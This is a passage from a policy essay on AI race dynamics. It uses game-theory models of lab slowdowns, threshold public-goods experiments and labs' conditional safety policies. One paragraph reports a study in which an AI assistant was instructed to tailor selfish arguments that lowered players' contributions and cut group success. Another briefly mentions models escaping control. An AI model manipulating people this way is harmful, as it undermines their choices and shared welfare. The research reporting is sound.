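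Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any delay. In between, it can last only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard, the numbers above and a discount rate of 3, their formula puts the longest tolerable delay at 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, and a hazard of 0.9 means a 59 per cent chance of disaster within that time. Pacing can thus survive a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats is more likely to destroy its own profits. When the danger is moderate, outside evaluators who work inside the labs could prevent a race by telling each firm sooner what the other is building.

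The results resemble Frank's. The hazard plays much the same role as dependence, since it determines how much firms lose if they don't hold back. As in Frank's product of costs and benefits, a firm that slows down gives up a share of profits that a disaster would wipe out anyway, so selfish firms hold back more as the danger grows. The leader waits while the follower races, much as better-endowed members contribute more in Frank's unequal groups. The middle region resembles Frank's version with accelerating benefits, but it has no counterpart in his simplest model, where each level of need has a single stable contribution.

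The model has only two firms, so it can't test the idea of a critical mass. Both firms have to slow down when they are level, but when one is ahead, it alone determines the frontier until the other catches up. A majority of two firms is both of them, so the model can't distinguish a measure that needs three labs out of five from one that needs all five. It also can't represent two firms slowing down while a third takes advantage of them.

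### An illustration with five labs

To see how lags affect a larger group, consider five hypothetical labs. Lab A leads, and labs B, C, D and E trail it by 1, 2, 6 and 12 months. A three-month slowdown means the frontier reaches each new capability three months later than it otherwise would. Assume that any lab outside the agreement continues at its usual pace.

A three-month slowdown needs A, B and C. If B carried on, it would reach each new capability only one month after A would have, and the slowdown would last one month instead of three. D can carry on without shortening the slowdown, because it is six months behind. A nine-month slowdown also needs D, but E can still stay out. A slowdown of more than a year needs all five labs.

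So the critical mass is a particular set of labs, and a longer slowdown requires a larger set. The table shows what happens if different labs try to slow down by nine months.

| Labs that slow down | How many | Actual delay at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, D and E | 4 | None |
| A, C, D and E | 4 | 1 month |
| A, B and C | 3 | 6 months |
| A, B, C and D | 4 | 9 months |

Three labs can delay the frontier six times as long as four, depending on which labs take part. But if the labs join in order of capability, each additional lab lengthens the delay. A alone can delay the frontier by one month, A and B by two, and A, B and C by six. The good is therefore step-level only if a shorter delay is useless, for example because a vital safety test takes the full nine months.

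Lags also make it clearer who has to act. Five equal labs would have to decide which three of them slow down, but in this example a three-month slowdown has to come from A, B and C, so A can't leave it to D.

On the other hand, the three labs can't replace one another. Suppose that only the full slowdown counts, and that it is worth 100 to each lab and costs each participant 25, as before. A gains from joining only if B and C both join. If A thinks each will join independently with probability p, its expected gain is 100 × p², which exceeds the cost of 25 when p is above 0.5. If any three labs would be enough, p would only have to exceed 0.29. For a nine-month slowdown, which needs four particular labs, p must exceed 0.63.

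A slowdown also shrinks the lead that makes it possible. After A, B and C have slowed down for three months, D trails A by three months instead of six. If they did the same again, D would catch up, and any further slowdown would need D to take part. A six-month lead therefore allows six months of slowdown in total, not six months every year, unless the leaders rebuild it.

### How far democracies can slow down

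Amodei's plan for pacing AI progress involves more participants at each step. Anthropic can admit outside evaluators by itself. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress require the frontier labs in democratic countries to take part, probably with their governments' help. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei adds that the steps don't have to happen strictly in this order.

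Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei as saying that the second step, pacing within democracies, "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian states, mainly China. If democracies slow down by more than that lead, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them and endanger national security.

In the illustration, A, B and C could stand for the American labs and D for the best Chinese one. The Americans can slow down by up to six months without D's participation. If they slow down by more than that, D develops dangerous capabilities before they do. Their extra restraint then no longer delays those capabilities, which should worry someone who cares only about accidents, and it puts D in the lead, which should worry someone who cares only about rivalry with China. The limit is six months under either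 concern.

According to Berkowitz, former Trump official David Sacks was among those who objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. The illustration supports this, since even a short slowdown shrinks the lead. But a lead can shrink a lot before it disappears, so the objection is much weaker against a three-month slowdown than against a nine-month one.

Estimates of the lead depend on who measures it and how. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

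Kimi K3 cast doubt on such figures two months later. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. In a test by UK AISI and CAISI, however, the best models took full control of a program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

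Later reports also disagree. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record. That figure is hard to convert into time, because gaining the last few points on a test may take a week or a year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested in late November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, immature chips and a crackdown on distillation.

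Lags evidently differ between abilities, and the lag that matters is in whatever ability makes a model dangerous. If the main fear is cyberattacks, a Chinese model that writes attractive websites doesn't reduce the time available. These estimates also mostly compare released models. If American labs keep their best models unreleased for longer than Chinese labs do, the real lead is larger than it looks.

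If the lead is about seven months, the American labs could slow down by three months and still be four months ahead. A nine-month slowdown would leave them two months behind. Amodei hopes that slowing down could add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, but on most of these estimates, the democracies can't gain that much time unless China takes part.

A long slowdown would probably also need more than one Chinese lab. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. If several of the Chinese labs are equally far behind, they would all have to join at once. Beijing might be able to bring them in together, but only if it wants to.

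The limit may be less strict if Chinese labs depend on American ones. *America First* suggests that pacing American labs would probably slow open models elsewhere too, although it describes this as speculation. Followers may learn from the leaders' products and published ideas, or train on their models' answers. If D could advance at only half its usual speed while A, B and C paused, they could pause for twelve months instead of six before D caught up. But a pause might also send customers and researchers to D and speed it up.

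Democracies could also try to lengthen their lead. Anthropic argues that they have a substantial advantage in computing power and should not squander it. According to Seth, the company also wants tighter export controls. If these slowed China down, American labs would have more room to slow down too. But the controls could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Leicht and Singer write that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering, partly out of fierce opposition to American attempts to contain China's economy. They think China's position may change if Chinese companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

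Some agreements would require less of China than a long slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels Amodei has in mind. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei argues that each side would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with a deterrent.

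Many safety measures hardly affect the lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates, short of a pause, would change America's position in the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Labs can report incidents or publish safety research while they continue to develop their models. The lead over China is therefore a reason to limit the length of a slowdown, but not to put off the other measures in the table.

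### Who writes the rules

If only a few labs matter for a slowdown, those labs could arrange it themselves, but Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, strongly objects to this approach. The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reports his view that a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not be in charge of making AI safe. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but calls the leading labs' plan a cartel, in which a handful of dominant companies would obtain an exemption from competition law, write the safety standards for the whole world and decide how fast the technology progresses.

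Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975, the American financial regulator gave official status to three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the risky mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985, European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that modern cars were so complex that manufacturers needed to control who could sell and repair them.

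A slowdown that binds only the leaders would not harm smaller rivals in this way. If A, B and C slow down by three months, D and E each gain three months on them. Customers are more likely to lose out, because they would wait longer for better models. Rivals who meet to discuss the pace of development might also start to discuss prices, so a government has good reason to supervise the talks and to limit any exemption to the slowdown itself.

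The objection is stronger against rules that the leaders write for everyone. An expensive testing requirement might be a minor nuisance for A and ruinous for E, even though E's models are a year behind the frontier. The argument that a few labs matter most supports placing special obligations on those labs, but not giving them authority over the rest. They may know best how to test advanced models, but they also have an interest in tests that their own models pass and their competitors can't afford.

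The credit-rating agencies are most relevant as a comparison for the evaluators who would work inside the labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing under moderate risk may depend on each firm learning quickly what the other is building. Evaluators who depended on the labs for their income might be slow to report bad news. Their independence is therefore necessary for the slowdown to work, and also for fairness to companies like Cohere.

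An agreement closed to new labs would also soon have the wrong members. Any slowdown beyond six months needs D, and a newcomer could catch up with C within a year. An agreement based on lags should therefore apply to any lab whose models pass a published level of capability, including labs that did not exist when the leaders signed it. Gomez's complaint about the rating agencies was that nobody else could find out how to qualify. The same mistake in a slowdown agreement would leave out a capable lab, which could then undo the others' restraint.

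## Experiments on whether higher stakes make people contribute

The three views differ on how labs' contributions combine, but all imply that a lab will contribute more when it has more to lose. The bacterial evidence for that idea was mixed. Experiments with people test it more directly, because an experimenter can raise the stakes or add a threshold while keeping the rest of the game the same.

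### A shared target and a risk of losing the rest

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a climate account. If the group had collected 120 euros by the end, the players kept the money they had left, and the experimenters spent the account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the group fell short, its members risked losing the rest of their money. The risk was 90 per cent for ten groups, 50 per cent for another ten and 10 per cent for the last ten.

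A player's expected payoff is the money she hasn't contributed multiplied by her chance of keeping it, the same kind of product as in Frank's model. Baseline success is the chance of keeping the money when the group misses its target, so d is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1. The threshold is always 120 euros, so if all six players contribute equally to reach it, each pays 20 euros and keeps 20.

| Risk if the target is missed | Kept if all pay an equal share | Kept on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
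|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

More groups succeeded when more was at stake, as all three views predict. The result in the bottom row doesn't show selfishness, because at a 10 per cent risk a group that pays nothing does better than one that meets the target. At 50 per cent, the two do equally well on average. Only the groups facing a 90 per cent risk clearly stood to gain by cooperating. Success was worth 16 euros to each member, but half of these groups still missed the target.

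Like other threshold games, this one has an equilibrium in which nobody pays, which helps explain the failures. High stakes make a better outcome possible but don't guarantee that groups reach it, and communication may help them do so. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used a similar game with groups of 3, 7 and 11, and found that even a very limited form of communication could get groups to act.

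*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a study by other researchers, repeated the game's 90 per cent condition with the original rules and compared it with groups whose members started with different amounts, from 20 to 60 euros. In the unequal groups, poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones, which is the opposite of what Frank's model predicts.

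*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two experiments in Spain that ran one round a day for 28 days. Groups of six had to contribute 300 of their 600 points each day to avert a loss. Szekely and colleagues, who ran the first experiment, found that higher risk increased cooperation, but that groups responded less to changes in risk once they had settled on a norm. If labs are similar, an alarming discovery would change their behaviour more while the industry's norms were still forming.

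A group that barely meets its target is also easy to push below it. For *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), Møller, Galdeman and colleagues recruited 1,283 people online to play five separate rounds in groups of up to five. Each player received 10 tokens a round, and if the group gave less than an average of 6 per member, its members faced an 80 per cent risk of losing the tokens they had kept. Before making a final choice, some players chatted with an AI assistant instructed to argue for giving either more or less.

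Groups without an assistant reached the target in an average of 3.75 rounds out of five. Groups with a cooperative assistant reached it in about 4.2, although the effect faded after the first round or so. Groups with a selfish assistant that tailored its arguments to the player reached it in only 2.0, and the effect lasted. That assistant lowered the average contribution by 14 per cent, from 6.3 tokens to 5.4, but it cut the number of successful rounds by 46 per cent. Møller and colleagues conclude that selfishness may be easier to entrench than cooperation. Some of the difference could come from the size of the changes the assistants suggested, since the selfish ones usually suggested giving two or three tokens less and the cooperative ones only one token more.

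### Does a threshold help?

Milinski's groups all faced a threshold, so their results can't show whether a threshold makes people contribute more. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared their threshold games with a version that had no threshold but the same chip prices and returns. Groups without a threshold bought 49 chips on average, compared with 151 for groups that knew the threshold was 150.

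This comparison overstates the threshold's effect, because only the threshold games threatened each player with a 15-euro loss. The game with the widest range of possible thresholds, in which groups bought 77 chips, helps separate the two effects. A selfish player has no reason to buy chips in that game or in the one without a threshold, but the prospect of a large loss added 28 chips. Groups bought another 74 when they knew where the threshold was. The split is rough, but it suggests that higher stakes raise contributions more when people can see what their contribution will achieve.

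Players also kept their pledges less often without a threshold. About two thirds of them pledged ten chips, the amount that would have been best for the group if everyone had bought it. Only a third of all players bought as many as they had pledged, compared with 98 per cent when the threshold was known.

Kas, Hardisty and Handgraaf (2021) made a cleaner comparison in *Steady steps versus sudden shifts* by giving both games the same maximum loss. They asked 120 people in Vancouver to imagine that they owned one of three companies on the shore of a lake. In the basic version, each company had 30 units of waste per round, which it could treat for 1 million dollars a unit or dump in the lake. In the linear game, every unit dumped cost the three companies 2 million dollars in total. In the step-level game, dumping up to 45 units between them cost nothing, but dumping more than that cost them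 180 million dollars in total. Dumping all 90 units cost 180 million dollars in either game.

Kas and colleagues estimate that companies with equal amounts of waste treated about 12 per cent of it in the linear game and 35 per cent in the step-level game. Self-interest can explain at least part of the gap. In the linear game, treating a unit costs a company 1 million and saves it only two thirds of a million, whereas in the step-level game treating waste pays for a company that is pivotal. Players in the step-level game were more likely to treat over half their waste if doing so would have kept the group below the limit in the previous round. There was no clear sign of this in the linear game. Contributions within a group varied about as much in both games, which counts against the explanation that the threshold simply gave players a number to aim at.

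The advantage of the step-level game shrank when companies had unequal amounts of waste. Cooperation in unequal groups started high and then fell steeply, while it held steady in equal groups. Frontier labs are also unequal, but the comparison is loose because a player with more waste has a bigger burden, not more wealth.

People contribute more when a threshold is raised, up to a point. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market*, tested three minimum contribution levels for a good that paid nothing below the minimum and paid more with each further contribution above it. Groups facing higher minimums contributed more at first, but they also fell short more often. With repetition, the extra contributions disappeared and groups usually failed to reach the minimum.

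*Provision of step-level public goods with continuous contribution* (Suleiman and Rapoport, 1992) found a similar trade-off with a pure step. Five players had five units each, and each member earned ten units if the group succeeded.

| Units needed, out of 25 | Share of units contributed | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 85% |
| 15 | 66% | 80% |
| 20 | 73% | 39% |

In a follow-up, the five players received between three and seven units each, and success at the highest threshold fell to 12 per cent. These results suggest that an agreement between labs that requires nearly full participation might well draw out more effort and still fail.

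The experiment closest to the five-lab example is in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986). Each of seven people had 5 dollars and could give all of it or none. If enough of them gave, everyone received 10 dollars, including those who had kept their money. When the group needed three contributors, 51 per cent gave, compared with 64 per cent when it needed five.

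The pivotality formula implies that purely selfish players would have given less often. When five contributors were needed, a player who expected each of the other six to give with a probability of 0.64 had a 33 per cent chance of being pivotal. Giving was worth about 3.30 dollars to that player and cost 5. When three were needed and the probability was 0.51, giving was worth only 2.25 dollars. Many players must have had another motive, such as fairness, or overestimated their chance of being pivotal.

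### The step return

Economists compare stakes across threshold experiments using the step return, the total benefit of the good to the group divided by the total cost of reaching the threshold. In the five-lab example with T = 3 and d = 1, the benefit is 5 × 100 and the cost is 3 × 25, so the step return is about 6.7. When d = 0.5, it is about 3.3. The corresponding measure for a linear good is the marginal per capita return, or what a contributor gets back for each unit it gives. In the example, this is 20/25 = 0.8 when d = 1 and 0.4 when d = 0.5. If nothing else changes, both measures are proportional to dependence.

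Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, pooled the results of earlier experiments and then ran their own with low, medium and high step returns. People contributed more when the step return was higher, just as they contribute more to linear goods when the marginal return is higher. The linear result is more surprising, because a selfish player loses by contributing whether the marginal return is 0.4 or 0.8, yet people contribute more at 0.8.

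The step return depends on the threshold as well as on how much the group needs the good. If all five labs had to contribute instead of three, the step return would fall from 6.7 to 4, although the labs would need the good as much as before. In Suleiman and Rapoport's game, it fell from 5 to 2.5 as the threshold doubled, and contributions rose because the group had to pay more to get the good. Croson and Marks's finding is therefore best read as a comparison between groups with similar thresholds.

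The step return does not include baseline success. If every lab received an extra 1,000 whatever happened, dependence would drop from 1 to 0.09, but the step return would stay the same. The step-return experiments therefore support the general idea that stakes matter, but not Frank's particular reason for it, that contributors give up a share of everything they have. Milinski's game comes closer to testing that reason, because members of a failed group lose what they have kept.

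### A race between two companies

Players in these games win no prize for beating each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them up and told them they each represented a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more that round, whatever the rival did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

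The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth 2 pounds, and companies that tied shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the race. A winner that had chosen Unsafe every time faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of a setback, depending on the version of the game, and one that had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. A total of 340 people completed the experiment.

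To see what selfish players would do, Fernández Domingos and Han first considered only two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. Two Safe players can expect 59 points each. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe player can expect 121.6 points if no setback occurs, so a player gains by switching to Unsafe unless the maximum risk is above about 0.515. Against an Unsafe rival, a Safe player loses the race and ends up with 5.4 points, while an Unsafe player can expect 68 if no setback occurs, so Safe is the better response only when the maximum risk is above about 0.921. Only Unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below about 0.515, and only Safe play is stable when it is above about 0.921. Between these values both are stable, and the race is a stag hunt.

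The 60 and 90 per cent versions both fall in the middle range, but they differ greatly. The same payoffs determine how confident a player must be that her rival will choose Safe before Safe becomes the better choice.

| Maximum risk | Stable outcomes | Confidence in a Safe rival needed to choose Safe | Choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe only | No level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | Safe or Unsafe | 68% | 56% |
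| 90% | Safe or Unsafe | 3% | 56% |

People responded much less to the risk than this analysis suggests they should. At 10 per cent risk, over a third of their choices were Safe, although Safe was never the better choice. At 90 per cent, over half were Unsafe, although even a small chance that a rival would play Safe should have been enough to make Safe the better choice. The researchers had planned in advance to compare 60 with 90 per cent, and they found no difference. They added the 10 per cent version later, with a different mix of nationalities. It had a higher rate of Unsafe play, but the difference is not statistically significant in their main analysis, which accounts for differences between participants.

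Allowing players to react to each other makes the theory fit worse. Always choosing Safe is no longer stable, even at 90 per cent, because a player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead of a Safe rival and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race, her risk of a setback is only 10 per cent, and she can expect about 99 points instead of 59. When Fernández Domingos and Han included two strategies that copy the rival's last move, the model predicted mostly Unsafe play at 10 and 60 per cent, with close to 100 per cent of choices Unsafe. At 90 per cent, it predicted a cautious form of copying, with about 2 per cent of choices Unsafe. The model thus predicts a sharp drop between 60 and 90 per cent, where the experiment found none. The researchers could reproduce the observed pattern only by assuming that players' choices were very noisy.

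A rival's last choice mattered more than the level of risk. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. The researchers looked for this effect only after their original hypotheses had failed, and in the statistical model they had planned beforehand, it is smaller and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence that "falling behind", the phrase in the paper's title, affects choices is weaker still. Being ahead made players more cautious if both players had just chosen Safe, but not if the player who was ahead had just chosen Unsafe.

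The danger in this race was also private: a setback hurt only the company that suffered it, so a Safe choice protected nobody else and was not a contribution to a public good. If people take so little notice of a danger to themselves, they might take even less notice of one they share with their rivals, although Milinski's students did respond to a shared danger. Competition may explain the contrast, but the researchers kept the prize the same in every version, so they can't tell whether it does. Running the race again without a prize for winning would help to answer that question.

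### Language models as players

AI models would be convenient subjects for studying races like this, because they are cheaper than people and available in any number. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the people in the original experiment. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people.

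Models with averages close to the human one did not necessarily play like people. The researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People played all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 per cent was the closest to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

The rival's last move best predicted what people did, whereas the level of risk best predicted what two of the Gemini models did. A researcher who had used those two models as stand-ins for people would have concluded that higher stakes matter a great deal in a race. Some models may also be unable to keep track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in only one, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out the position after a move only 22 per cent of the time.

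### Players and firms

The obvious objection to all these experiments is that students playing for small sums are unlike firms with investors and rivals. The recent online studies drew on a wider range of people, but the sums were just as small. In the AI race study, participants could earn at most 5 pounds on top of a fixed fee.

Small sums alone don't invalidate the results. Multiplying every payoff in Milinski's game by a million would leave the equilibria unchanged, and a pivotal player would still gain by paying. Small sums are a much more serious problem where people gave more than self-interest required. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game without a threshold, most players bought either no chips or exactly ten, the number available at 10 cents each. Their generosity cost them a euro at most and usually stopped when the price went up. It would be rash to expect a lab to give up three months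 of sales for the same reason. Experimental contributions to linear goods are therefore probably a poor guide to how firms behave, while people's responses to being pivotal are a better one because they are in people's own interest.

Firms might even cooperate more reliably than students when their interests favour it. They have analysts to work out whether they are pivotal, lawyers to write binding contracts, and years to deal with the same few rivals. But investors who expect a return within two years may care little about a disaster ten years away, and a chief executive whose pay depends on beating competitors has a reason to race that Milinski's students lacked. Experimenters also tell their players exactly how large the risk is, whereas labs have to estimate it and can choose to believe a low estimate if they want to race.

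Evidence on firms would have to show what they give up when the stakes change and little else does. An accident at one lab that alarmed the whole industry would provide such a case. Researchers could record how long each lab delayed its next model, and how much of its computing power it used for safety, in the months before and after. If labs at the frontier and labs far behind it reacted alike, the stakes would be the likely cause. If only the labs that could affect the outcome reacted, that would support the idea that being pivotal matters. Researchers would need to separate measures that protect the lab itself, such as guarding its servers, from those that mainly help others, such as publishing a safety method, because an alarmed lab has reason to protect itself even if it contributes nothing to the common good.

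Older industries could supply a longer record of whether higher stakes make firms contribute. An accident at one nuclear power station can lead to public anger and stricter rules for every operator, so operators with many reactors have more to lose from a competitor's carelessness than those with one. If higher stakes make firms contribute, the larger operators should have paid more than their share of joint inspections and training. An experiment would be quicker than a historical study. Real managers would decide in teams and answer to people playing investors. The sums would still be small, but the experiment would test whether having to justify a sacrifice to shareholders makes people less willing to make one.

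## What labs have said they would do if others joined

The players in those experiments could only choose whether to contribute, but labs can also announce the conditions under which they would hold back. Those conditions are a clue to how labs think their efforts combine. A lab that believes in a critical mass should offer to slow down once a certain number of others do, while one that thinks only its closest rivals matter should name them. Even a selfish lab that regards safety as a linear good might offer to hold back if everyone else does, since each of the five labs in the example gets 75 if all contribute and nothing if none do.

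### Safety policies that depend on rivals

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), a brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that by October 2025 thirteen organisations had published a policy on when to hold back dangerous models. At least six of them compared a model's risk with that of competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, let it lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

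This reasoning treats safeguards as a weakest-link good. If a terrorist can get help from one unguarded model, safeguards on the other four don't protect anyone. Google DeepMind came closest to saying this in September 2025, when it wrote that some of its measures would reduce risk for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". For five equally capable labs, that means a threshold of five. In February 2025, it had also written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it later removed that line.

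Williams and colleagues doubt that the risks combine in this way. They point out that if one careless model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, a second could double that chance. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of people who use careless models. Even the terrorist might not know which model is unguarded, or might do more damage with two models than with one. To the extent that harms add up like this, a lab that lowers its safeguards because a rival has done so makes matters worse. If several labs had OpenAI's clause, one careless developer could allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

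The brief also compares the labs to five asbestos mines where a worker has spent time. Exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. He would have fallen ill even if he had avoided any one of the mines, yet some courts would hold all five liable. If courts treated labs the same way, a lab would have a private reason to keep its safeguards even when it was not pivotal.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. The first version of its policy, from 2023, committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. From October 2024, a clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this scheme. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral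 commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer).

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the company listed as current on 2 December 2026 took effect in July. In it, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. An appendix lists three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

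| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
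| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Suppose three of Anthropic's four close rivals take strong precautions and the fourth does not. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this case, just as it has not promised to delay if none of them take precautions. If Anthropic thought four careful labs out of five were enough, it would probably have promised to delay here. Its promise to wait when it is clearly ahead fits the view that a leader can hold back the frontier alone until its rivals catch up. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

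In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments, but would rather it withdraw them openly than break them silently.

### Two reasons to wait for others

A lab may refuse to act alone because its restraint would achieve nothing unless others joined, which is a claim about how contributions combine. It may also refuse because it would lose too many customers and researchers to its rivals. Heavy losses for the first lab can create a tipping point even when the good is linear.

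In the five-lab example, a lab gains 20 from its own contribution to a linear good when d is 1, and the cost has so far been a flat 25. Suppose instead that the cost falls by 5 for each other lab that joins, because a lab falls less far behind when its rivals slow down too.

| Other labs that join | Gain from joining | Cost of joining | Pressure to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
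| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

This lab won't contribute alone but will gladly join two others. An outsider might conclude that safety requires contributions from three labs, although each contribution adds the same amount. The labs also find it easier to keep cooperating than they would with a step-level good, and once all five have joined, none gains by leaving.

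Google's clause was about benefits, Kaplan's remark was mainly about costs, and Anthropic's policy mentions both. A lab's refusal to slow down on its own is therefore poor evidence of a critical mass. Knowing which labs it is waiting for is more informative.

### June to September 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a pause among labs worldwide. According to Axios, no frontier lab had openly done so before. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that it expected Anthropic would slow down or pause temporarily if "other developers at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same (quoted in Lawfare). The condition is based on capabilities, so labs far behind the frontier don't count. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and this one leaves open whether all the labs near the frontier must slow down or only most of them, how long the pause would last, and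 who would verify it.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not promise to slow down, even conditionally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

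OpenAI did pause its model training for a while that summer. Altman said that the incident involving Hugging Face had forced the company to do so, according to Axios. A lab can evidently pause alone when its own systems have just failed. But such a pause also protects the lab itself, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up to reduce a danger that came from the whole industry.

In his September essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not anyone else acted. The evaluators could then check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Limits on the pace of progress, by contrast, would depend on other labs, and some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

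The heads of the other leading labs replied the same day. Berkowitz reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of them said in their replies how much their lab would slow down, when, or who else would have to join. Altman came closest to acting when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

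That night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they had wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that shield them from competition, or had been trying to influence the election.

Whether Sacks's test is fair depends on how safety efforts combine. If safety is linear, a lab that cares even slightly about others has reason to start alone, so waiting for the government looks like an excuse. If several close rivals must all slow down, even a sincere lab might refuse to start alone because its restraint would achieve little, so a refusal wouldn't show that the lab was bluffing. A better test would be whether labs take the steps that don't depend on their rivals and state precisely what would make them take the remaining steps.

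### An accord without a slowdown

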